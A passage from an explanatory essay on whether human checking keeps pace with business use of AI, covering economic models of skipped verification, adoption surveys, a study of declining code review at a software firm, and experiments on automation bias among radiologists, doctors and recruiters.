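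This result depends on the cost of checking not falling too. Catalini and colleagues accept that better monitoring tools could lower it. A second AI system could also do the checking very cheaply, but they warn that two systems trained on similar data will tend to miss the same errors. Suppose the first system makes a mistake in 1 per cent of drafts. If the checker misses a tenth of those mistakes, 0.1 per cent of drafts still go out wrong, but if it misses nine-tenths because it was trained on similar data, the figure is 0.9 per cent. Catalini and colleagues assume that the overlap in errors is large but do not measure it.

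Firms use unchecked AI in the runaway risk zone because it can be in their own interest. Suppose settling a claim costs an insurer $10 by hand and $1 with AI. Having a handler on $30 an hour spend twelve minutes checking the AI's work adds $6. If 0.1 per cent of unchecked claims contain an error and each error causes $100,000 of harm, the average harm is $100 per unchecked claim. An insurer that bears all of this harm will choose to check, because a checked claim costs it $7 and an unchecked one costs it $101. But if claimants bear all but $2,000 of the harm from each error, an unchecked claim costs the insurer only $3. It then has no reason to check, although the total cost to the insurer and claimants is still $101. How much of the harm the insurer bears depends largely on liability rules.

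Firms can also check too little when the losses are their own. Catalini and colleagues cite Zillow Offers, a house-buying business that collapsed in 2021 after its pricing algorithm systematically overvalued homes. Zillow itself bore much of that risk, so this looks more like misjudgement than a cost pushed onto others.

### Jobs with the checking taken out

A firm can also keep its staff and stop asking them for careful work. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a firm that can see a worker's results but not her effort, and that cannot fine her. Careful work always gives a good result, while merely passable work does so with probability q. To get careful work, the firm must pay at least

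(cH − cL)/(1 − q),

where cH and cL are the worker's costs of careful and passable effort. If passable work means approving the AI's draft unread, then 1 − q is the AI's error rate, and a $2 difference in effort gives the same bonuses of $20, $200 and $2,000.

Fahn and colleagues themselves keep q fixed and assume that AI saves more effort on passable work than on careful work. Suppose a good letter is worth $50 to the insurer, and passable work produces a good letter 80 per cent of the time. Before AI, a careful letter costs the handler $10 of effort and a passable one $6. The insurer must pay her $20 a letter for careful work, which leaves it with $30. If her next-best job is worth $5 a letter to her after effort, the insurer could instead pay her $11 for passable work, but it would make only $29, so it offers the careful job.

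With AI, careful work takes $8 worth of the handler's effort and passable work only $1 worth. The pay needed for careful work rises to $35 a letter, which would leave the insurer making $15. The insurer can make $34 by paying $6 for passable work, so it switches to that. After effort, the handler is now $5 better off per letter, down from $10. The insurer gains $4 a letter, which is less than the $5 she loses.

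Sometimes both sides lose. If her next-best job were worth $9.50 a letter, the switch would leave her and the insurer each 50 cents worse off. The insurer would then rather not have the AI, but it may be unable to prevent workers from using it, because they can use chatbots without telling their employer.

Fahn and colleagues call the two kinds of work "good jobs" and "bad jobs". A good job includes judgement, verification and responsibility for quality, while a bad job is narrower and more standardised. In this example, the number of handlers stays the same and a person still approves every letter, so counting the people in the loop would not reveal that the checking had stopped.

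### When less checking is the right answer

A reasonable objection is that people *should* check less when errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a $2 check is worth doing only if an error would cause more than $2,000 of harm. If the likely mistake is to overpay a claimant by $500, the insurer saves money by not checking, and nobody else has a reason to complain because the insurer bears the loss.

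Qi and Wang (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, which models a worker dividing limited effort among projects. When the AI improves, she spends less effort on each project and completes more of them. Total performance rises as long as she judges the AI's ability correctly. If she overrates it, she puts too little effort into each project, and over some range a more capable AI can make the combined result worse.

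A human check may also add very little. Alex Moehring of Purdue University and his collaborators studied several hundred professional radiologists and found that those with an AI tool did about as well on average as those without it, although the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists. According to Wharton Human AI Research, Moehring suggested that firms might do better to fully automate decisions where the AI's confidence is high and save people's attention for the harder cases.

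The objection is persuasive for small errors that the firm pays for itself. It is much weaker when the harm is large, as with the $100,000 letters, where each check was worth fifty times the effort. It also fails when the harm falls on claimants, because the insurer's saving is then poor evidence that skipping the check was a good idea.

Errors that repeat are another exception. The calculation above assumes that errors in different letters are independent, but an AI system that misreads a new flood exclusion may misread it in every flood claim. Suppose each change to the policy has a 1 per cent chance of causing such a mistake, which would affect 5,000 letters and do $500 of harm in each. The expected harm is $25,000 per change. Carefully checking fifty flood letters after each change would cost $100 and very likely reveal the problem, so it is well worth doing, though checking all 5,000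 would be wasteful.

The insurer also needs some checks to know that errors are rare. If it stops checking when the error rate is 0.1 per cent, it may not notice a rise to 1 per cent. Qi and Wang cite a related model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

These arguments all come from models, but one field experiment fits part of the prediction. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had professional recruiters assess job applications and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes the writer Ethan Mollick's description of the set-up. The 181 recruiters each judged the mathematical ability of 44 applicants, using data from an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could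 compare their judgements with real scores.

Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse AI. The recruiters with the worse AI put in more effort, spent longer on each CV and were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. They also got better at working with their AI over time. These effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, which suggests that experience alone may not keep people alert.

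The result matches what the contracting paradox predicts for a firm that keeps its bonus fixed. An insurer that paid $50 per correct letter would get careful checks and no wrong letters with the 10 per cent system, but no checks and 1 per cent wrong letters with the 1 per cent system. However, Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the AI, not the reward for catching its mistakes. His recruiters may have decided that checking was not worth the effort, or they may have trusted the AI too much. An experiment that also varied the bonus could distinguish these explanations, because a larger bonus should lead people to check more if they had thought it wasn't worth the effort, but should have much less effect if they had thought there were no mistakes to find.

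## How fast firms deploy AI and whether checking keeps up

Many surveys would count an insurer that pays for an AI system as an adopter, whether its claims handlers never use the system, use it to tidy up their emails, or rely on it to draft every letter. The insurer would also count as an adopter whether the handlers read those drafts properly or approve them unread. Deployment has got ahead of checking only in the last case, which hardly any survey measures.

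### What the adoption figures count

The best official measure of US business use of AI is a Census Bureau survey that asks a nationally representative sample of businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Between 21 September and 4 October 2026, 24.6 per cent had, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that relays the Census data. The share was 17.3 per cent in early November 2025, so it grew by about two-fifths in eleven months.

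Large firms use AI more than small ones. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six most recent surveys and found that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. The share of firms using AI therefore understates the share of people who work at firms that use it. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI last winter, or 32 per cent when weighted by employment.

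Comparisons with older Census figures are misleading because, until November 2025, the survey asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, which left out uses such as bookkeeping and marketing. EIG, a think tank, reports AI use of 10 per cent for September 2025 on the old question and 17.3 per cent for November on the new one. The change in wording probably explains most of that increase.

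Other sources give much higher numbers. More than half of US businesses paid for an AI product or service as of September 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). This figure counts purchases rather than use. It also appears to come from Ramp, a corporate-card company whose customers may not be typical. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

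For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI somewhere. Among organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 per cent were "scaling" AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22 per cent.

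"At least one part" can be a small part. Among respondents outside the 6 per cent who reported the largest gains from AI, no more than about one in ten said their organisation was scaling agents in any given function, such as marketing or human resources. McKinsey advises companies on AI, so it has an interest in showing that firms with ambitious plans do better.

Only 37 per cent of respondents attributed any operating profit to AI, about the same as in 2025, although many reported lower costs in particular functions. This weakens the claim that firms save money at once. The insurer saves on wages only if it employs fewer handlers or gives each one more claims, and it must also pay for the AI and for fitting it into the office's work. About one in five respondents said running costs had led their organisation to limit its use of AI.

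### What managers report about oversight

The consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025. Under the heading "AI agents are scaling faster than the guardrails", its *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that 74 per cent of companies expect to use agents at least moderately within two years, while only 21 per cent have a mature model for governing them.

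The comparison is unfair because it sets a forecast of use against the present state of governance. At the time of the survey, 23 per cent of companies were using agents at least moderately, almost the same as the share with mature governance. These may not have been the same companies, so some could well have been using agents without adequate controls. But the two totals don't show that use had already outpaced governance. Whether it will depends on how much governance improves over the two years of the forecast.

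Deloitte says mature governance includes limits on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring, and records of what agents did. These are useful, but an insurer could have all three and still employ handlers who approve drafts without reading them. The respondents also judged their own organisations.

Deloitte describes the sample as covering organisations "on the leading edge of AI", so it may not represent firms in general. The same page offers to help readers deploy agents, and Deloitte benefits from finding that governance is lacking because it sells advice on it. There were only fifteen follow-up interviews, but they are more concrete. Some leaders had discovered AI models running in production without formal oversight, and one found that the organisation had no clear list of the AI tools it was using.

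Small firms seem to have fewer formal rules. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its training programme for small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that about 74 per cent of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees should use it. This may not matter much for a shop with three employees, because the owner can check the work herself. And only 18 per cent of the AI users had fully integrated it into their core operations.

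### Software as a test case

Programmers leave much better records than claims handlers do. On most teams, a developer who wants to change the code submits a *pull request*, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect and comment on. If they approve it, someone *merges* it into the product. If the change turns out to be a mistake, someone can *revert* (undo) it. Each step leaves a dated record, so researchers can see whether anyone checked the work.

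*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used these records to study a mid-sized company that makes customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

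The company met the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The typical request also got larger, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Not all of the increase was due to AI, which He and colleagues estimate raised output by a factor of about 1.5. They compared developers' output before and after they began using AI, and with that of coworkers in the same month. The estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

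Reviewing changed even more than writing did.

| Share of pull requests | At the start | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages don't show how much the total number of pull requests grew. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. People did more checking than before, commenting on about 65 pull requests instead of 39, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

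This resembles the case of the insurer with a hundred drafts per handler. A typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. A silent approval could follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so we can't tell from the records exactly how much attention was lost. Late in the study, the company also began to let some changes through with AI review and automatic approval.

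Checking fell because of the volume of work, and it fell for all code, whether or not AI wrote it. Among pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to merging.

### Why the code did not obviously get worse

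If reviewers had been catching many serious mistakes and then stopped, we would expect more bad code to be merged and later reverted. Instead, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. He and colleagues also found that, in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to open a new feature there.

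The share of proposed changes that the company merged also held fairly steady, falling from 91 to 85 per cent. This is weaker evidence than reverts, because a lenient reviewer merges bad code along with good. Reverts depend on somebody finding a problem after the reviewer has approved the change.

So less human checking did not quickly lead to worse work at this company. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or many of the old human reviews may never have caught much. Either explanation would be evidence against the premise that using AI safely requires people to check it, at least for ordinary business software.

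The flat revert rate is a limited measure of code quality. A steady rate on more pull requests still means more mistakes, and reverts per developer did rise, though by less than pull requests did. Developers revert changes that cause trouble they notice soon. They are less likely to revert code that works but is hard to maintain or has an undiscovered security flaw. He and colleagues say they can't rule out such problems. They also warn that the company may have applied the AI label mainly to safer changes, which would make AI-written code look better than it is.

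A similar measure would be even less reassuring in a claims office, where a claimant may simply accept a wrong refusal.

Evidence from other companies and projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, many of them prominent AI developers. Pull requests with traces of AI were less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people accounted for it. Among developers the paper calls fleet operators, the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from about 50 per cent before AI agents arrived to below 30 per cent. Even the earlier rate was lower than their colleagues' rate.

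*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that work from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than human work. It also found that people merged the agents' work faster, possibly because the changes were smaller and more focused.

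### More code, but not many more products

Unchecked code does harm only if somebody uses it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, through three generations of AI tools. Tools that finish a line of code increased the number of saved changes by 40 per cent. The increase reached 140 per cent when developers added interactive agents, and 180 per cent when they also added agents that work on their own. But releases, the finished versions that people can install, rose by only about 30 per cent.

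Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it, fix it and approve it. If writing code were 36 per cent of the work behind a release, making it 2.8 times as fast while everything else took as long as before would raise the number of releases by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that if human effort became 10 per cent more expensive relative to AI, developers would cut the ratio of human to AI effort by only about 2.5 per cent. In four app marketplaces, they also found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

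This is evidence against the claim, because it suggests that AI's output mostly waits for human review instead of bypassing it. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes waited longer for review, but the company also let more and more work skip it. Waiting for review protects customers only as long as managers tolerate the delay, and managers with a target to double output have a good reason not to.

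AI companies report that AI writes much of their code. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its AI system, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code and that engineers reviewed and accepted it. Both companies sell AI coding tools, and each decides for itself what counts as AI-written.

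In an independent study, *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written code. They estimate that AI wrote 29 per cent of the functions (short, self-contained pieces of code) that American developers published in the programming language Python, but that this raised the number of code contributions by only 3.6 per cent. The share of code written by AI is therefore a poor guide to how much extra work there is to check, and an even poorer guide to whether anyone checks it.

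### Cutting jobs before the results are in

If most firms can't yet see an effect of AI on their profits, something other than proven savings must be driving at least part of the deployment. For *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance* (2026), Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed about 1,000 executives in December 2025. About 60 per cent said their organisation had already cut headcount in anticipation of AI, and about a third of those called the cuts large. Only 2 per cent had made large cuts because of AI they were already using.

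Laying off workers before an AI system arrives can weaken oversight, because the firm may need those workers to check the system's output. An insurer that dismisses five of its ten claims handlers in advance halves its capacity to check the AI's drafts without knowing how many errors they will contain. If the system performs poorly, the remaining five have to discover that while also handling the workload of ten people.

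Other surveys find far fewer cuts. In McKinsey's survey, 14 per cent of respondents at organisations using AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year, although 32 per cent had predicted this the year before. But Tinkoff and colleagues found that the share predicting cuts over the next year had risen to 39 per cent. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, but on average they expected it to cut jobs by 0.7 per cent over the next three.

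The 60 per cent and 14 per cent figures are hard to reconcile. The samples differ, and "in anticipation of AI" is a loose description that could cover a hiring freeze with several causes. Counting layoffs alone would also miss the hires that firms skip. *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, from the trade publication PYMNTS, reports that small firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay someone off. In most of these surveys, managers expect more from AI than it has delivered so far.

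Executives also have reasons to blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway, because it sounds better to investors than admitting to weak sales or overhiring. When Block laid off staff, Jack Dorsey pointed to what AI tools now made possible, but the company had also hired heavily during the pandemic. Both explanations could be true. To judge AI's role, an outsider would need to know which teams lost people and what AI those teams were using at the time.

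Some firms have changed their minds about replacing customer service workers with AI. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said too much emphasis on cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people for that work again. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system, which it said had reduced the number of calls. The employees' union said calls were increasing. In August the bank reversed the decision and admitted it had not assessed the jobs properly.

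AI seems to have been a real cause in these two cases, since both companies had put a system to work on the tasks in question. Both cases also look like misjudgement, as at Zillow, because the companies themselves suffered from the poor service. It is mildly encouraging that both corrected their mistakes, Klarna after more than a year and the bank within a few weeks. However, mistakes in customer service are easy to see, because customers complain and calls pile up. A firm that saves money by sending out wrong refusals would get no such warning, and its profits might even rise. The bank's workers also had a union that contested its figures, and many office workers have no union.

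### The argument that deployment is slow

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against the idea that AI is advancing faster than society can manage it. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades.

They begin by separating progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. A new model can appear in months, but it affects people only when organisations use it for real work, which happens only as fast as organisations change. Factory owners gained little from electric motors at first because they replaced the steam engine but kept the old layout. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them.

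Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. An AI system may not perform as well in use as it did in testing, so a careful organisation has to try it in the real setting, which takes time. Their example is a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer had reported good results, but an independent study found it missed two-thirds of cases. Experiences like this make hospitals more cautious, and regulators add further delay.

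They also dispute the assumption that commercial pressure works against control. An AI system that makes frequent, unpredictable mistakes is a bad product, so firms that sell or use AI have a reason to make it reliable. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. If they are right, demand for checking will rise along with deployment, and firms will pay for it. They accept that competition can lead firms to neglect safety when the harm falls on others, and they see this as a matter for regulation in each industry.

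Many of the figures above fit this view. Three-quarters of American businesses had not used AI in the previous two weeks. Nearly two-thirds of McKinsey's respondents couldn't attribute any profit to AI. In Deloitte's sample of enthusiasts, only a quarter had moved at least 40 per cent of their AI experiments into real use. Software releases also rose only modestly, as we would expect if human work sets the pace.

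The figures by industry seem to fit less well with Catalini and colleagues' expectation that full automation would come last to finance and healthcare. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 33.9 per cent of finance and insurance businesses were using AI in May 2026, against 19.8 per cent of all businesses. Healthcare is also slightly above the national average, and Kent Applied reports a rise from 18.1 to 27.6 per cent in under a year. But the Census question covers any business function, so a clinic that uses AI to write appointment reminders counts the same as one that uses it to diagnose patients. These numbers therefore can't show whether AI is spreading quickly in dangerous work.

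The company that He and colleagues studied is harder to reconcile with the view that checking will keep up. In less than a year, a firm with an ordinary commercial target let about a third of its code changes skip human review. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that customer-support software isn't dangerous, that the company replaced the missing human reviews with automated ones, and that reverts stayed flat. They could add that He and colleagues chose an unusually favourable site, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, and that the study describes its results as closer to an upper bound than an average.

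But even if AI spreads slowly across the economy, firms that already use it may check its work poorly. A firm might spend three years deciding to let AI draft its letters and then stop reading them within a month. The claim depends on how fast AI's output grows compared with the capacity to check it, and a national adoption rate provides almost no evidence about that. Many decisions also fall between customer-support software and medicine. For example, a wrongly refused insurance claim can ruin a family without injuring anyone, and the insurer may neither face a safety regulator that could stop it nor lose enough customers to notice the problem.

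## Automation bias and misplaced trust

Even if an insurer gave its claims handlers twelve minutes to check each AI draft and paid them well to do it, they might still approve plainly wrong letters because they believe the AI over the photographs in front of them. Psychologists call this automation bias. People follow automated advice, or fail to act without it, even when other available evidence shows they should do otherwise.

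### Two kinds of mistake

A handler makes an error of commission if she approves a refusal drafted by the AI even though the policy clearly covers the damage. She makes an error of omission if the AI, which usually flags suspicious invoices, fails to flag a forged one and she misses it too, though she would have spotted it working alone.

In a flight simulation study published in 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found two kinds of error among participants who monitored instruments with an automated aid that was usually right. These participants missed events that the aid failed to flag more often than people working without it. They also followed the aid's wrong instructions when other instruments, which they knew were reliable, contradicted it.

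Complacency, a related problem, means checking a system less than its real error rate and the stakes call for. A complacent handler may do no harm for months if the drafts are right, whereas automation bias only shows when the AI is wrong. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who explained both as problems in how people allocate their attention.

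A handler who skips a check only because it isn't worth her effort, as in the contracting paradox, isn't showing misplaced trust, because she hasn't misjudged the AI.

People can also trust automation too little. In algorithm aversion, they reject an algorithm's advice even though it is better than their own judgement. In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Victor Riley called relying on automation too much *misuse* and neglecting it when it would help *disuse*. They used a third term, *abuse*, for when designers and managers automate work without proper regard for how this affects the people doing it.

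John Lee and Katrina See argued in 2004 that designers should aim for calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do. This means trust should vary between tasks if the system's accuracy does. If the AI gets 99 per cent of burst-pipe claims right but only 80 per cent of flood claims, a handler should read the flood letters much more carefully.

### Radiologists and false ratings

The clearest measurements of automation bias come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several, including a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and twelve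 of the other forty were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. Part of the gap exists because correct suggestions helped, so the table doesn't show how much wrong suggestions lowered accuracy compared with working alone. Sánchez also points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

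A smaller study of errors of omission did compare aided with unaided work. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader found 71 per cent alone but only 39 per cent with the AI. The study deliberately included many AI errors, so its results are also a poor guide to how often such mistakes happen in a clinic.

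Some of this may have little to do with machines. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, doctors received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. It reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Handlers might therefore defer just as readily to a senior colleague, although an AI system can draft far more letters in a day than a colleague can.

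### Doctors with language models

The radiologists in these studies saw a rating or a mark on an image, while a claims handler receives something closer to the fluent written conclusions of a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. The advice was error-free for half of the doctors and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other half.

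Doctors given correct AI advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given advice with errors in half the cases scored 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the effect on the affected cases was about 28 points. The gap appeared even though consulting the AI was voluntary. About 70 per cent of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Because the trial had no group without AI, it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not whether doctors with the flawed AI did worse than they would have done alone.

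Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. After answering each question, the doctor saw an answer from an AI system that cites medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The doctor judged whether the cited sources supported the AI's answer and could then change their own.

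Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones, so the AI was a clear help overall. (Some of the gain could have come from simply thinking about each question twice, since no group did that without AI.)

In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors gave up their right answer in 2 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, and in 15 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly vary how convincing the sources looked. Still, these doctors had read the evidence before they decided. A handler could likewise check a letter conscientiously and still wrongly approve it because it quotes a real policy clause that doesn't apply.

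### Ignoring good advice

The dermatologists also failed to correct their answer in 61 of the 171 cases (36 per cent) in which they were wrong at first and the AI was right.

An earlier randomised trial by Goh and colleagues suggests that this can cancel out most of the benefit of a good system. They gave 50 American doctors complex written cases and let some of them use the language model GPT-4. Sánchez reports that the doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial did not test these explanations.

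Sánchez offers another explanation, also untested. A radiologist can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If so, doctors may both follow bad advice and ignore good advice because they can't easily tell the two apart. Deciding whether an exclusion applies to a flooded kitchen seems closer to diagnosis than to checking a marked spot.

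Dell'Acqua's recruiters put less effort into each CV when they had better AI, yet even they seem to have overruled it too often. Collins calculates from the results that they were right 72.3 per cent of the time without AI, 75.4 per cent with an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time, and 74.4 per cent with one that was right 85 per cent of the time. Accepting every recommendation from the better AI would have raised their accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

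The two groups with AI therefore differed by only one point in raw accuracy. The recruiters with the better AI did worse on a measure that took their confidence into account, but the difference only narrowly reached statistical significance. Collins doubts that it would appear again in a repeat experiment, though he is more optimistic about the finding on time and effort. He also notes that the descriptions recruiters read said one system had performed "very well" and the other "well", so the wording may have mattered as much as the stated accuracy.

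### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also do a poor job of combining good advice with their own judgement, even when they pay attention and know how accurate the AI is. Suppose a handler estimates the cost of a repair by averaging the figures from three equally reliable sources: the photographs, a phone call and a plumber's report. The AI has read only the plumber's report and repeats the plumber's figure. If the handler adds the AI's figure to the average as a fourth estimate, she counts the plumber's twice.

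If the plumber's figure is $1,200 too high and the other two are right, counting it twice raises her error from $400 to $600. If the photographs are off by $1,200 instead, counting the plumber's figure twice reduces her error from $400 to $300. If each source is wrong equally often, her average error stays at $400, but her worst errors get bigger. She is therefore better off without the AI if large errors do disproportionate harm.

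Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. In their model, λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. They measure how informative each source is by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. The person's own evidence has precision τ<sub>H</sub>, the AI's has τ<sub>A</sub>, and what everyone knew beforehand has τ<sub>0</sub>. Someone working alone has an expected squared error of 1/(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>). If she uses the AI and treats its evidence as entirely new, the error is

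1/T + 2λτ<sub>A</sub>/T², where T = τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub>.

The first term is the error she would have if all the AI's evidence were new, and the second is the error added by overlap. When less than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with hers, using the AI always reduces her error. With more overlap, a weak AI increases her error, and it helps only when τ<sub>A</sub> exceeds (τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>)(2λ − 1).

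The table shows the expected squared error when two-thirds of the AI's evidence overlaps with hers and τ<sub>0</sub> and τ<sub>H</sub> are both 1.

| Precision of the AI | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | **0.50** | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | **0.49** | 0.53 |
| 1.3 | 0.50 | 0.46 | **0.43** |

The best arrangement changes from the person alone, to the person and the AI together, to the AI alone. If she allowed correctly for the overlap, the two together would always do at least as well as either alone. Her check loses its value in the last row only because she combines the evidence badly.

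Amin and colleagues do not measure the overlap in real jobs. They cite a 2023 study of radiologists by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues as evidence that people make this mistake. Telling a handler to be more vigilant would not correct it, but showing her which documents the AI had used might. Amin and colleagues also suggest training AI to predict what people miss rather than what they already know.

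### Small differences in skill

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show that reliance on AI can be very uneven even without bias. In their model, a worker knows exactly how good the AI is and chooses the best of three options: doing a task by hand, giving it to the AI and checking the result, or giving it to the AI without checking. Each option's value to her changes gradually with her skill at checking, but she switches completely when a different option becomes the best.

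In the paper's illustrative example, a worker gets 75 per cent of tasks right by hand and the AI gets 65 per cent right. Two workers are equally quick by hand, fast enough that the tasks take them little effort, but they differ slightly in how well they check the AI's work. Delegation becomes worthwhile above a certain level of checking skill. The worker just below that level does everything herself, while the worker just above it gives everything to the AI, catches about 35 per cent of its errors, redoes those tasks and ends up with about 74 per cent right. The better checker produces slightly worse work because she values the effort she saves more than the lost accuracy, a trade-off her employer may not agree with.

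Huang and colleagues apply the model to one clinician's diagnoses, counting a case as correct only if all 14 findings matched the experts' view. The clinician got 17 of 38 cases right alone and 15 with AI, while the AI alone got 14. Using the AI cut the time per case by about a third. The model implies that the clinician caught only about 9 per cent of the AI's errors. The two-case difference could easily be chance, and the exercise is meant to demonstrate the method, not test it. But it illustrates how a manager who counts finished cases could favour faster work even if fewer diagnoses were correct.

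### What reduces the errors

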